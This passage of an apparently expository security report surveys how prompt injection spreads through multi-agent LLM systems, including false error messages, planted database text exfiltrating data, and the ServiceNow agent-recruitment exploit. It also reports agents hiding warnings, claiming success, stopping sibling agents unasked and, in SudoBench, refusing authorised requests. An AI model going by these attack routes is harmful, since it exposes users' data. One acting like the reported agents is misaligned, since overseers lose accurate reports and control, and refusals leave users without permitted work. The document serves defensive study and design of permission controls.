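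But a subagent can easily be better watched than its orchestrator. For example, the support desk's mail agent might have to send everything through a gateway that checks each recipient against the customer's record and blocks messages containing other customers' data. The company might leave the orchestrator's briefs unread because the orchestrator has no tools. An attacker who took over the mail agent would then struggle to send stolen data anywhere, while one who took over the orchestrator could tell the records agent to credit an account without anyone seeing the instruction. The gateway would do little to stop false messages, though, since an email confirming a fraudulent refund would go to the right customer and contain nobody else's data.

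The amount of oversight an agent receives seems to depend more on what it does than on its rank. Products concentrate their checks on actions that look dangerous, such as running commands or changing things outside the project, and mostly let agents read files freely. This is reasonable because reading a file rarely does harm by itself, but it is also how hostile text gets in. An agent that only reads and reports may therefore be highly exposed while its actions get few checks. Many subagents fit this description, as does any orchestrator that opens the files itself.

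### Approval fatigue

Requiring a person to approve everything that subagents do can weaken oversight if the requests become so frequent that people stop reading them.

The best evidence comes from OpenAI's own use of Codex. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted a user, but the automatic reviewer handled them instead, approving 713 and refusing seven. If those decisions were right, a person reviewing the same actions would have had to approve about 100 for every one they refused.

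Trębacz and colleagues describe three ways in which users respond to so many interruptions. Some switch to a mode with no restrictions. Others write rules that approve whole classes of action in advance. A sizable minority inside OpenAI had allowed every command that begins with "python", which covers almost anything a program can do, and one person had given Codex standing permission to start another copy of itself with safeguards off. Users also approve requests they don't understand, because they are tired or lack expertise. OpenAI saw the broad rules in its internal traffic, but it gives no figure for how often tired users approve something harmful.

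More agents should mean more approval requests. In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) argue that five agents can turn what the user thinks of as one operation into five requests, and that an attacker could time a dangerous one for a busy period. They add that the screen may show only the first agent's purpose while another agent makes a payment. They give no measurements to support these arguments. They used a language model to help list the threats and had an expert check the list. Their claim that requests grow "exponentially" goes beyond their example, in which five agents produce five requests.

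Requiring more approvals could let more harmful actions through, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the company requires the support manager's approval only for the kinds of action that account for 30 percent of harmful ones. With ten requests a day, the manager reads them carefully and catches 80 percent of the harmful ones, which is 24 percent of all harmful actions. The company then requires approval for everything, which produces 200 requests a day. If the manager now catches only 10 percent of harmful actions, the company stops fewer than before. The wider rule helps only if the manager catches more than 24 percent.

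In OpenAI's tests on artificial cases, its automatic reviewer blocked 99.3 percent of actions caused by prompt injection that would have run an attacker's code, stolen secrets or uploaded data. When the test also included deletions and tampering, the rate fell to 90.2 percent, although Trębacz and colleagues considered most of the missed cases too minor to block. The reviewer also blocked 90.3 percent of actions in which an agent went too far without any attacker involved. An automatic reviewer doesn't get tired, but nobody gave people the same cases, so we can't tell from these figures whether it does better than an attentive person. OpenAI's testers also misled it into approving commands, and it doesn't check what an agent does inside the sandbox.

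The usual response to approval fatigue is to reserve human approval for actions with serious consequences. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes how the company does this in its own work. For example, Codex can connect freely to expected destinations but needs approval for unfamiliar ones. Codex and Claude Code both let other companies make similar choices. In Claude Code, a rule can force an approval prompt even in auto mode. According to Blake Crosley, Codex has since 24 November allowed a single connected tool to have its own reviewer, so a person could approve outgoing mail while a model reviews the other requests.

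At the support desk, the manager might have to approve only large refunds and emails to new addresses, and see nothing from the ticket reader. That would reduce the requests to a number a person can read. But it would not necessarily stop the false approval, because a request containing only "credit £400, approved by a manager" omits the source of the claim of approval, as the ticket reader's notes did.

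## How a compromise passes from one agent to another

The manager who approves a £400 credit sees only what an agent wrote about it, and most agents at the support desk likewise depend on what other agents write. The orchestrator works from its subagents' reports, the subagents work from its briefs, and the records agent also relies on the notes file that the ticket reader fills in. In some products a new subagent starts with a copy of its parent's memory, and in others an agent can find another agent and ask it for help. An attacker who has compromised one agent can use any of these five routes to reach a more powerful agent.

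Researchers have demonstrated all five routes, but often on models that have since been replaced, so many of the reported success rates are probably too high for current products. The routes come from the way developers connect agents, and they stay open when a company upgrades its models.

### Reports sent up to the orchestrator

Suppose an attacker takes over the ticket reader, which then reports that a customer wants a copy of their records sent to a new email address. The orchestrator hasn't read the ticket, so it may tell the records agent to fetch the records and the mail agent to send them. Both agents would be doing their normal jobs, but the attacker would receive somebody else's data.

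Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, tested whether a compromise could pass between agents in three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT. They distinguish the content that an agent returns from its metadata, meaning the status reports and error messages that an orchestrator uses to decide what to do next. In their attack, a web page or file contained a false error message. The agent that opened it reported the error as if the system had produced it. The orchestrator then tried to work around the supposed problem by having another agent run the attacker's program.

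Triedman and colleagues report that when the message was in a web page, the attack succeeded in an average of 45 to 64 percent of runs, depending on the framework and the type of orchestrator, although averaging their figures for individual models gives about 49 to 77 percent. Older prompt injections almost never worked on the same systems. GPT-4o never ran the harmful program when a user asked for it directly, but it did so in 58 to 90 percent of runs when running it seemed to be the way to get past an error. But small details made a big difference. MetaGPT's average fell from 45 to 3 percent when the message was in a local file instead.

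One agent's refusal didn't always stop the system. In one run, the coding agent refused to produce a harmful program. The file-reading agent wrote one itself, with a comment warning against running it, and a third agent ran it. In several other runs, the coding agent noted in the code that the program was harmful, but told the orchestrator only that it had succeeded. Like the Haiku subagents' summaries, which left out suspicious signs, the text that the orchestrator acted on didn't include the warning.

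Attacks sometimes succeeded more often when the orchestrator was more capable. In a version of the attack that stole personal data, the success rate was higher with GPT-4o as the orchestrator than with GPT-4o-mini in all four comparisons. Triedman and colleagues think this is because stronger orchestrators complete long tasks more reliably, including those set by the attacker. They tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 models, all long superseded.

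Naik and colleagues traced a compromise from one subagent to the orchestrator and then to another subagent. The attacker planted text in a public database table to steal employees' Social Security numbers from a private one. The researchers wrote ten planted texts, each in one version that used knowledge of the database's layout and one that didn't. They combined these with five ordinary questions and three sizes of database, and ran each combination ten times, for 3,000 runs per model. A run counted as a success only if the correct data reached the attacker's address.

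| Model in every role | Runs per theft, layout known | Runs per theft, layout unknown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 4 to 6 | 7 to 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 to 17 | 14 to 20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17 to 23 | 34 to 56 |
| o4-mini | one theft in 1,500 runs | none in 1,500 runs |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | none in 1,500 runs | none in 1,500 runs |

The ranges cover the three database sizes, but size made little difference. Hiding the layout helped somewhat, but three of the five models still leaked the data. The attack was sometimes visible because it also interfered with the user's question. GPT-4.1 answered 92 to 100 percent of the questions correctly without planted text, and 62 to 78 percent with it.

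Naik and colleagues then combined the most resistant model with the weakest. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the orchestrator and GPT-4.1-mini as the subagents, the attack succeeded once in every 6 to 16 runs, not much less often than when GPT-4.1-mini filled every role. GPT-4.1-mini had paraphrased the planted instruction in a way that hid its purpose, so the report Claude received contained nothing suspicious. With the models swapped, the attack never worked in four of the six conditions, and it took 84 and 250 runs in the other two. The database and mail agents changed models together, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the reader. Still, it suggests that a strong orchestrator gives a weak reader little protection against takeovers, as Wang and Mannby found for forged records.

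Claude's perfect record also depended on the attacker's goal. In a smaller system without a mail agent, the attacker planted text with instructions to copy the private data into the public table. This worked on Claude Sonnet 4 once in 78 runs with the smallest database and once in 450 to 500 with the larger ones. Naik and colleagues suggest that Claude's training against phishing made it less likely to send data to an unfamiliar email address.

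Naik and colleagues also tried the copying attack on the database agent alone, with no orchestrator between it and the user. GPT-4.1 leaked data about three to five times as often with an orchestrator as without one, while Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked data slightly less often with one. These results suggest that a company can't count on dividing the work to give the protection that Liang and colleagues saw. Every model Naik and colleagues tested is now out of date.

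### Briefs sent down to a subagent

A compromised orchestrator can spread the compromise to every other subagent through its briefs. The records agent's job is to follow those briefs, and a brief to credit a particular account looks the same whether the request came from the support manager or from a hostile ticket.

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tested whether models would do something for another agent that they refused to do otherwise. They tried to get 18 models to install malware in three ways:

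- In a message from the user, the instruction worked on 17 models.
- Hidden in a document that the agent read, it worked on 15.
- When one agent read the document and asked a second agent to carry out the instruction, it worked on all 18.

In the last set-up, the first agent answered the user's questions but could not use the command line. The second could, and its only job was to carry out the first agent's requests. Gemini 2.5 Pro and two Llama models had refused the instruction when they read it in a document, but ran it when it came from another agent. In every successful run of that kind, the user also received a correct answer to the original question.

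The 100 percent figure means that every model Lupinacci and colleagues tested installed the malware at least once in up to 18 attempts, not that every attempt succeeded. The second agent also had little reason to refuse, because its developers had told it to run another agent's commands. The first agent passed on the command without the pressure and odd phrasing that might have given the injection away. A better comparison uses the most effective wording for each route, which worked on 78 percent of the models through a document and on all of them through another agent. These models date from July 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have replaced them.

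Lupinacci and colleagues gave three of the models a narrower tool, meant only for testing network connections. The attack from one agent to another then failed on all three, because the receiving agent took the network address from the request and ignored the rest. The tool didn't protect agents that read the hostile text themselves. The attack between agents worked again when the tool was a file-search program that can run other commands.

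Orchestrators sometimes brief a second subagent to check the first one's work, which can also spread the compromise. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) describes a run in which MiniMax-M3 orchestrated four subagents on the smaller MiniMax-M2.5. The user wanted a summary of a page about programming that contained a planted instruction to delete a file. The first subagent deleted the file and returned the summary. The orchestrator sent another subagent to verify the summary, and that subagent read the same page, confirmed that the summary was accurate and carried out the deletion as well. The final answer didn't mention the missing file. This is a single run chosen to illustrate a failure, so it can't show how often verification fails this way. The same thing could happen at the support desk if the orchestrator sent a second ticket reader to check the first one's account of a hostile ticket.

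### Memory copied to a new subagent

Suppose the support desk is busy and the orchestrator starts three extra mail agents, giving each a copy of its own whole conversation. If that conversation already contains a hostile instruction, all three agents receive it, even though none of them has read the ticket it came from.

Cai and colleagues demonstrated this copying in OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent framework. They gave the main agent a rule to read out a certain file whenever a user mentioned a keyword, then had it start a subagent whose only task was to tell jokes about history. When someone used the keyword with the subagent, it also read out the file, including changes made to the file after the subagent started. The test shows that subagents inherit instructions, but because the rule was harmless and came from the experimenters, it doesn't show how often a model would obey a hostile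 one.

Copies also make a compromise harder to remove. Cai and colleagues derive this from a simple fact about OpenClaw's design. If a subagent starts at time *t*₀, then

subagent's inherited memory = parent's memory at *t*₀

and nothing updates the copy afterwards. If the support manager finds the hostile instruction at noon and deletes it from the orchestrator's conversation, the mail agents that started at eleven still have it. A correction would not reach them either. If every subagent copies its parent's full memory, the instruction also passes to any subagents that they start.

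Cai and colleagues didn't test this kind of clean-up, but they did demonstrate the problem of outdated information, using a shared file. The main agent read the file, found the word "SAFE" and recorded that it had verified the file. Meanwhile, a compromised subagent changed the word to "COMPROMISED", but the record of a successful check remained. At the support desk, the orchestrator might confirm that an account's refund limit is correct just before a compromised agent changes it. Cai and colleagues propose a shared log of changes and withdrawals that agents consult before they act on something they inherited or read earlier. An agent could still ignore the log, so they also suggest a stronger version in which the framework rejects any action based on outdated information.

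Cai and colleagues' last demonstration used subagents with the same parent. One reported the price of Bitcoin every 30 minutes, while another updated the price every ten seconds. When the experimenters told the first to stop the second, it did so without the main agent's permission. A compromised mail agent could likewise stop the reviewer before it checked a draft. Cai and colleagues point out that users would probably notice a task that suddenly ended, but by then the email might have gone out.

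They compared OpenClaw with two other open-source frameworks, Hermes and Agent Zero, which start subagents only for single tasks:

| | OpenClaw | Hermes and Agent Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Subagents that keep up a conversation | Yes | No |
| What a new subagent starts with | The parent's full context | Instructions for its role, plus what the parent includes |
| Whether later corrections reach it | No | No |
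| Whether a conversational subagent can stop a sibling | Yes | Not applicable |

The two simpler frameworks are safer in some respects, mainly because they have fewer features. Cai and colleagues warn that the frameworks' developers could introduce the same problems by adding the missing features without access rules. In Claude Code, only a fork copies the parent's conversation in this way.

Cai and colleagues repeated the OpenClaw attacks with five more models, including GPT-5.2-Codex and DeepSeek-V3.2, and all the attacks worked. They give no success rates, so a model could have resisted most attempts and still appear vulnerable. The results are good evidence that the framework permits these routes, but they only weakly indicate how reliably an attacker could use them.

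### Files that an agent reads later

An agent can also pass on a compromise long after its task ends. For example, the ticket reader might copy a passage from a hostile ticket into the notes file on Monday, and the records agent might open that file on Thursday to settle a different complaint.

*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, 2026) divides this kind of delayed spread into three events. An agent saves an attacker's text in persistent storage, an agent later reads it into its context, and that agent then takes a risky action. The saved text is harmless until an agent reads it. Older security practice treated writing to files as the main threat to a system's integrity, and reading them as mainly a threat to secrecy. Zha and Wang argue that reading can be the more dangerous operation for a language model, because the text it reads can change its actions.

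Planted text in a file may reach another agent without anyone opening the file on purpose, because some frameworks load saved notes or task lists into an agent's context at the start of each session or on a timer. In three open-source frameworks, Zha and Wang found 31 of these automatically loaded stores that an agent could write to with its normal permissions. They showed planted text passing from agent to agent in all three frameworks, but have not published detailed success rates and are withholding the frameworks' names while the developers work on fixes.

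Agents may spread planted text even when it was not designed for a particular system. Cross (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* that OpenAI's automated attacker found injections that made agents copy the planted text into their own emails and files. OpenAI disclosed this in September 2026 and said it had seen no effects outside its simulations.

Saved text also loses the record of where it came from. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* gives the example of a help-desk agent that hands a case to a billing agent along with a contaminated summary from its memory. The billing agent receives the summary as authenticated background. Testing the two agents separately would miss the problem, because one would appear to be handling routine tickets and the other making routine refunds.

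### Agents that find and recruit each other

So far, the orchestrator has decided which agent does what. Now suppose the company lets any agent that can't finish a task look for another agent that can. The ticket reader could then bring in the records agent directly, and the attacker would no longer need to get anything past the orchestrator.

ServiceNow, which sells software for running help desks and other business processes, built a feature like this into its Now Assist agents. In November 2025, The Hacker News reported that Aaron Costello, a researcher at the security company AppOmni, had found a way to abuse it. Costello's account, which AppOmni published, describes a test using two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents. One read and categorised support tickets, and the other could read, create and change records. Only an administrator could use either agent.

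Costello also created an ordinary user who could file tickets but couldn't read anyone else's. The attack then went as follows:

1. The ordinary user filed a ticket with instructions in its description, addressed to any agent that read it.
2. The administrator asked the first agent to deal with the ticket.
3. That agent followed the planted instructions, which called for the contents of a confidential ticket, and recruited the record-management agent to get them.
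4. The second agent read the confidential ticket and copied its contents into the ordinary user's ticket.
5. The ordinary user opened their own ticket and read the stolen text.

The second agent could do this because Now Assist agents normally run with the rights of the person who starts the session, in this case the administrator, rather than those of the person who wrote the instructions. In other tests, Costello got agents to promote an ordinary user to administrator and to email the contents of records to an outside address. ServiceNow's prompt injection protection was on throughout.

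Three default settings made the recruitment possible. Both language models that customers could choose, ServiceNow's own and one from Azure OpenAI, let agents discover each other. The platform put agents into the same team when a customer deployed them to the same chat channel, and it marked each newly published agent as discoverable. A customer could therefore unintentionally connect a harmless agent that reads tickets to a powerful one that manages records.

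ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended and updated its documentation to explain the risks more clearly. This is right in the narrow sense that no access control failed, since the administrator was allowed to read the confidential ticket. But the administrator had only asked for help with a ticket, and the agents used the administrator's rights for a request from someone else.

Costello advises customers to use supervised mode for tools that change records or send email. One setting overrides this by making all of an agent's tools run unsupervised if any of them does. It is off by default, and customers should leave it off. Costello also recommends a separate team for each task, containing only the agents it needs. The ticket categoriser could then no longer recruit the record manager. This wouldn't stop the first agent from following planted instructions, but it would limit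 what the agent could do.

AppOmni, which sells continuous monitoring, also recommends it. Costello's account shows that the default settings allowed the attack, but it includes no success rate or real victims, so it doesn't show how often an attacker would succeed.

### How this differs from movement through a company network

In the enterprise intrusions, the attackers moved by taking control of something that gave them access, such as Microsoft's old test application or Drift's tokens. Costello's ordinary user never obtained the administrator's password or token, and the recruited agent did the work with rights it already had. Computer scientists use the term "confused deputy" for a program that misuses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Triedman and colleagues apply the term to subagents that pass on an attacker's request as their own.

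This makes detection and recovery harder. The login records would show the usual agents using their usual accounts. Salesloft could cut off the intruder by revoking the Drift tokens, but the support desk would have no stolen token to revoke. It would have to find the hostile text and every summary and copy of it in notes, saved memories and running agents.

Attackers can still steal credentials from agents, which makes the attack look much more like an ordinary intrusion. ClawBeat's *A single prompt was enough to hijack every AI agent* (2026) summarises a demonstration by the security company Zenity Labs on Bedrock AgentCore, Amazon's platform for running agents. A single injection made one publicly accessible agent reveal its temporary cloud credentials. By default, those credentials gave access to every other AgentCore agent in the same account and region, including private conversations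 and long-term memory. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found similarly broad default permissions in the platform's starter toolkit. An attacker with such credentials can reach other agents without having to fool them, along paths that an identity graph would show.

A stolen key also works every time until somebody revokes it, while planted text may fail at any step. If three agents in a row must each be fooled, and each falls for the text half the time, the attack reaches the end in only one attempt out of eight. An attacker who can try again has much better odds. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is

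1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

GPT-4.1 leaked the private data in about one of every 42 runs with the smallest database and an attacker who didn't know its layout. At that rate, the chance of at least one theft would be about 91 percent after 100 questions that involve the planted text. The attacker would only have to plant the text once, because each such question from the company's own users is another attempt.

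The calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, but the chance varied with the planted text. Some texts almost never worked on GPT-4.1, while the best kind succeeded about once in 10 to 17 runs, so the attacker's choice of text could matter more than the number of attempts. Repetition also helped in a small test in *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*. One request to an orchestrator with subagents failed in all five trials when the attacker made it once, but succeeded in three of five when the attacker repeated it up to 15 times.

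The odds that an injection succeeds at each step depend on which model reads it. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) tested single agents and found 132 tasks in which injections compromised GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted the injections in 119 of them. An injection that compromises one agent may therefore fail against the next if that agent runs on a different model. But in legal tasks, Opus was much worse at resisting planted instructions that looked like ordinary steps in the work, as requests from other agents usually do.

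No study has compared all five routes in a current system. Paul and Nandy's test comes closest. In it, a compromised agent's messages succeeded 36 percent of the time when they carried instructions to the recipient and 26 percent when they tried to route work outside the intended chain of agents. The test used models from 2024, and models have become more resistant since then. OpenAI reports a sixfold reduction in GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on its hardest test of direct injection, although that test covers instructions typed by a user, not requests from other agents.

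The last difference is that an orchestrated system has a path from each subagent up to the orchestrator by design, because a subagent that reported nothing would be useless. In the network that Dunagan and colleagues studied, many paths from minor machines up to powerful accounts were accidental, and administrators could remove them without stopping anyone from working. The orchestrator also briefs the other subagents, so a compromise can get from any subagent to any other in two steps. The support desk could stop the ticket reader from writing to the notes file, which would close its most direct path to the records agent. But the path through the orchestrator would stay open as long as the ticket reader's reports could contain whatever a customer had written.

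## Least privilege for agents that delegate

A company can limit what an attacker gains from a weak component by giving that component fewer permissions. The support desk's ticket reader, for example, can only search the help pages and write notes. But an attacker who compromises it can still credit an account or send an email, because other agents act on its notes. Permission rules therefore have to cover those agents too.

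### Two ideas from older computers

Least privilege means that every program and user should have "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder made it one of eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), a list that Levchenko reproduced for a security course in *CSE 127* (2017). Its main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error, which suits agents because they sometimes do harm without any attacker.

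Two of their other principles matter here. A system should refuse anything nobody has explicitly permitted, and it should check every access instead of relying on an earlier approval.

Least privilege doesn't stop a program from misusing the permissions it needs. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells a nearly true story about a compiler at a company that rented out computer time. The compiler kept usage statistics in its own directory, so the operating system let it write to any file there, including the company's billing records. Customers could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The customer didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records with debugging output.

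The compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and its own licence, and couldn't keep them apart. Limiting its licence to the statistics file would have protected the billing file, but a customer could still have overwritten the statistics. Hardy's solution was a capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may use a particular object. The customer gives the compiler a ticket for the output file with the request, and the compiler uses that ticket to write the output. A customer who has no ticket for the billing file can't make the compiler write to it.

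An agent that runs with its user's full rights is in the same position as the compiler in the confused deputy problem. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) reports that agents by default can call any of their tools at any time, even after hostile text has entered their context. If such an agent follows an instruction in a ticket, it does so with rights it was given to serve the user.

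*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) turns this into a test. An agent is a confused deputy if it opens something, such as a salary database, that it is allowed to access but the requesting user is not. For prompt injection, the test has to use the permissions of whoever wrote the injected text. In the ServiceNow case, that was an ordinary user, not the administrator who started the session.

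### Effective reach

When the deputy is a separate agent, a list of each agent's permissions hides the problem. Effective reach is everything an agent can cause to happen, through its own tools and through agents that act on its output. Write P(*a*) for agent *a*'s own permissions, and draw an arrow from *a* to *b* if *b* acts on what *a* writes. Then

reach(*a*) = P(*a*) ∪ P(*b*₁) ∪ P(*b*₂) ∪ …

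where *b*₁, *b*₂ and so on are all the agents that the arrows from *a* lead to, directly or through other agents.

For this calculation, the support desk's notes file counts as an arrow and not as a permission. The ticket reader's only permission is then to search. Its notes go to the records agent, which can read and write customer records. Its reports go to the orchestrator, which has no tools but briefs the mail agent, which can send mail. So

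reach(ticket reader) = {search, read records, write records, send mail}.

The ticket reader has one permission of its own, to use a search tool, and can reach three more through other agents. If the company took away the search tool, the ticket reader would have no permissions of its own but could still reach the other three.

The company can shrink the reach only by changing what the other agents do with ticket text. Suppose it bars the records agent from using its permissions on the strength of that text, or bars the orchestrator from briefing anyone on the strength of it:

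| Who is under the bar | What the ticket reader reaches |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Search, read records, write records, send mail |
| The records agent | Search, send mail |
| The orchestrator | Search, read records, write records |
| Both | Search |

The restriction has to apply to the text wherever it appears. If the orchestrator ignored only the ticket reader's reports, a customer's claim could still return to it in the records agent's report, and the reach would be four again.

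*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) recommends keeping two graphs for this reason. One records who gave authority to whom, and the other where text came from and where it can go. A decision about a tool call should use both.

A reach of one is safe but not very useful, because the support desk has to act on tickets. A workable rule would let the records agent open only the account of the customer who filed the ticket, and refund a charge only if it appears twice in the payment records. The ticket would then start the work, but the evidence for the refund would come from the payment records. Counting permissions also gives a £5 credit the same weight as deleting every record, so a company would have to list what each permission allows as well as how many there are.

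### What subagents get by default

Cai and colleagues found that OpenClaw, an open-source framework, gives a subagent every tool except four for managing sessions, whatever the subagent's job. These tools include the command line, the file system, a web browser and all installed plugins. In their test, a subagent ran a harmful program disguised as a music file and set it to start whenever the user logged in. OpenClaw didn't block any of the steps or ask for confirmation. The researchers had switched on command-line access for the experiment, so they weren't testing a default installation.

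In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) examined three other popular frameworks, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, and found that none limits a hijacked subagent by default. They attacked only LangGraph, using a scripted agent in place of a model, and inspected the code of the other two. They work for VotalAI, which sells software for this problem. But Mellafe Zuvic (2026), an independent researcher, reached a similar conclusion in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, an audit of LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the toolkit that connects agents to the payments company Stripe.

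Mellafe Zuvic distinguishes choosing which tools an agent has from checking whether a particular call may go ahead, given its actual amount and recipient. None of the audited frameworks performs that check by default. In a demonstration with simulated payments, LangChain carried out a call that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account, because the tool existed and the account number had the right format. A separate program that compared the account with a list of approved ones refused the same call.

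| System | Default limits on subagents or tool calls (2026) |
|---|---|
| OpenClaw | All tools except four for managing sessions |
| Hermes, Agent Zero | Nothing ties tools to roles, though Hermes asks the user about some critical commands |
| LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen | The developer's choice of tools |
| LlamaIndex, Stripe's toolkit | The developer's choice of tools or actions, with no check on amounts or recipients |
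| MCP's authorization rules | Tokens expire and work on only one server, but nothing narrows them when an agent delegates |
| Codex | Subagents inherit the parent's sandbox |

None of these defaults matches a subagent's permissions to its task. Codex comes closest to a firm limit, but it gives a subagent that only needs to read one file the same sandbox as one that rewrites the project.

A model that is told who is authorised to do what, and left to decide for itself, still lets some attacks through and turns away legitimate work. *SudoBench* (2026) tested models with pairs of requests, one authorised and one not. Models refused 40 percent of the unauthorised requests when they had no information about authorisation, and 86 percent when they had full information. They completed only 61 to 63 percent of the authorised requests in every condition. In 22 percent of the failures that *SudoBench*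 examined, the model refused because the material seemed sensitive, without referring to anyone's authorisation.

### The capability registry

Cai and colleagues propose taking the decision away from the model. Their capability registry is a central record of what each subagent may do. When an agent starts a subagent, it registers the tools that the subagent's role requires, and nobody can change the entry afterwards. The parent can't grant anything that it doesn't hold itself. Software outside the model then compares every tool call with the entry and refuses whatever isn't listed. If φ(*b*) is the set of tools registered for subagent *b*, then

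access(*b*) ⊆ φ(*b*)

no matter what text the model reads or writes. Stopping another agent also counts as a permission, which only the target's direct parent can hold.

The registry would have blocked the disguised program at its first step, because the subagent's role didn't involve the command line. Cai and colleagues derive this from the design and give no test results.

The false refund would pass every check in the registry because the ticket reader is allowed to search and write notes, and the records agent is allowed to change records. The registry limits each agent's own permissions but not the requests agents can send each other.

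The rule about parents also conflicts with least privilege at the support desk. The orchestrator has no tools, but under this rule it would need permission to change records before it could start a records agent, and permission to send mail before it could start the mail agent. The orchestrator, which reads every subagent's reports, would end up with every permission in the system. A company could avoid this by separating the right to pass on a permission from the right to use it, or by having ordinary software, rather than the orchestrator, issue each subagent's permissions.

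### Permissions that last for one task

A registry entry lasts as long as the subagent does, but *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) issues a separate token for each approved request. In its banking example, permission to send money lasts 30 seconds and covers one payment. The agent must have checked the balance first, and the recipient must appear in a source the company trusts, such as the user's request, not just in a document the agent has read. An agent can pass its token to a subagent, but only for the same action on the same resource, and the passed token can't last longer or allow more uses than the original.

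They tested this on two standard collections of tasks with planted injections, AgentDojo and InjecAgent:

| Model and test | Attack success without tokens | With tokens | Drop in ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, AgentDojo | 45.6% | 5.1% | 3.1 points |
| GPT-5.4, AgentDojo | 33.2% | 0% | 7.2 points |
| GPT-4o, InjecAgent | 23.2% | 8.6% | 3.9 points |
| GPT-5.4, InjecAgent | 12.0% | 0% | 2.0 points |

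These are good results with modest drawbacks, but the conditions were favourable. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote the rules after reading the descriptions of the test tasks, although they froze the rules before the runs. They ran each condition once and didn't test attackers who adapt to the defence. Some of the attacks that still succeeded against GPT-4o had nothing to do with tools, because the attacker only wanted the agent to write something. The others got through gaps in the rules, such as a tool argument that nobody had marked as sensitive.

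Whether these tokens would stop the false refund depends on which fields the rules protect. If the rules protect only the recipient, the refund goes through, because the recipient is a real customer. If they also protect the amount and the approval, the records agent can't take either from the ticket alone.

Their system also lowers an agent's trust score after each refused call. By default, an agent loses the right to change anything after two refusals and loses all its permissions after three. This is a sensible defense against an attacker who keeps trying, but it could also make it easy for a vandal to shut down the support desk, since three tickets that each trigger a forbidden call would disable the agent that reads them.

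Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, separated the token's effect from the model's behaviour. He let a model choose its next action after reading hostile text, saved the request, and submitted it once with a broad token and again with tokens limited to the task. Across five small models, the broad token let harmful actions go ahead in 8.9 to 37.8 percent of cases, while the limited tokens let none through. The limited tokens didn't make the models any harder to fool, since the models chose 2,054 actions outside their tasks under either kind of token.

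The zero overstates how much harm the limited token prevents, because Hagverdiyev counts an action as harmful only if it falls outside the permissions he wrote for the task, and the token refuses exactly those actions. A false refund from an agent that is allowed to issue refunds would not count. Two more elaborate kinds of token, one tied to its holder and one checked by a separate policy program, did no better than the simple kind on this measure.

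The same applies to the result of Dantuluri and Sundi's simulation, where a compromised subagent could perform all 8,100 actions in the system with an ordinary shared credential and 1.5 on average with a narrowed token. This reduction holds however large the system grows, but it measures only what the subagent can do with its own token. The ticket reader's own token already limited it to one action.

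### Taking permissions back

Permissions also need to end when the task does. Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, arrange permissions in a tree, so that cancelling one agent's permission cancels those of every agent below it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the failure this prevents, in which someone stops a supervising agent but its delegates keep running. It adds that cancelling a permission must interrupt agents mid-task, because a check at the start would miss a later cancellation.

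This would help with the mail agents that copied a hostile instruction from the orchestrator at eleven o'clock. The support manager can't easily remove the instruction from their memories, but could revoke their permission to send mail.

In tests by Tran-Truong and colleagues, one open model proposed what the attacker wanted in 42 of 45 attempts and another did so in 44 of 45, but software outside the models blocked every proposal. In a test with several turns of conversation, the leak rate fell from 84 to 20 percent, and the agents still completed all their tasks.

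They also prove that checking permissions alone can't stop every leak. Suppose the mail agent may send account data to customers. The check covers who is acting, for what purpose, what kind of data is moving and where it is going. All of these can be the same for an email with one invoice and an email with a hundred, so the check must allow both or refuse both. If the recipient is the attacker, allowing both leaks the data. Only a control that inspects the contents or quantity can tell the two emails apart.

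### Policies that change during the task

Agents often learn which tools they need only after starting a task. If a user asks an agent to complete the to-do list in an email, for example, nobody knows which tools that requires until the agent opens the email. Permissions fixed in advance would either be very broad or fail to match the task.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by letting a language model write the permissions. The model drafts a policy from the user's request, for example that the agent may search only for emails from Alice, and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A conventional program then checks whether each change narrows or widens the permissions. It applies narrower permissions immediately, but wider ones need approval. A planted instruction might cause the model to propose something dangerous, but the proposal can't take effect without somebody's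 consent.

With GPT-4o, Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9 to 1.0 percent, and on a second test from 70.3 to 3.9 percent. Shi and colleagues report little loss of usefulness. In their test on a system with a coordinator and six subagents, Progent stopped more than 95 percent of previously successful attacks. One policy covered the whole system, so splitting a forbidden task among several subagents would not have bypassed it.

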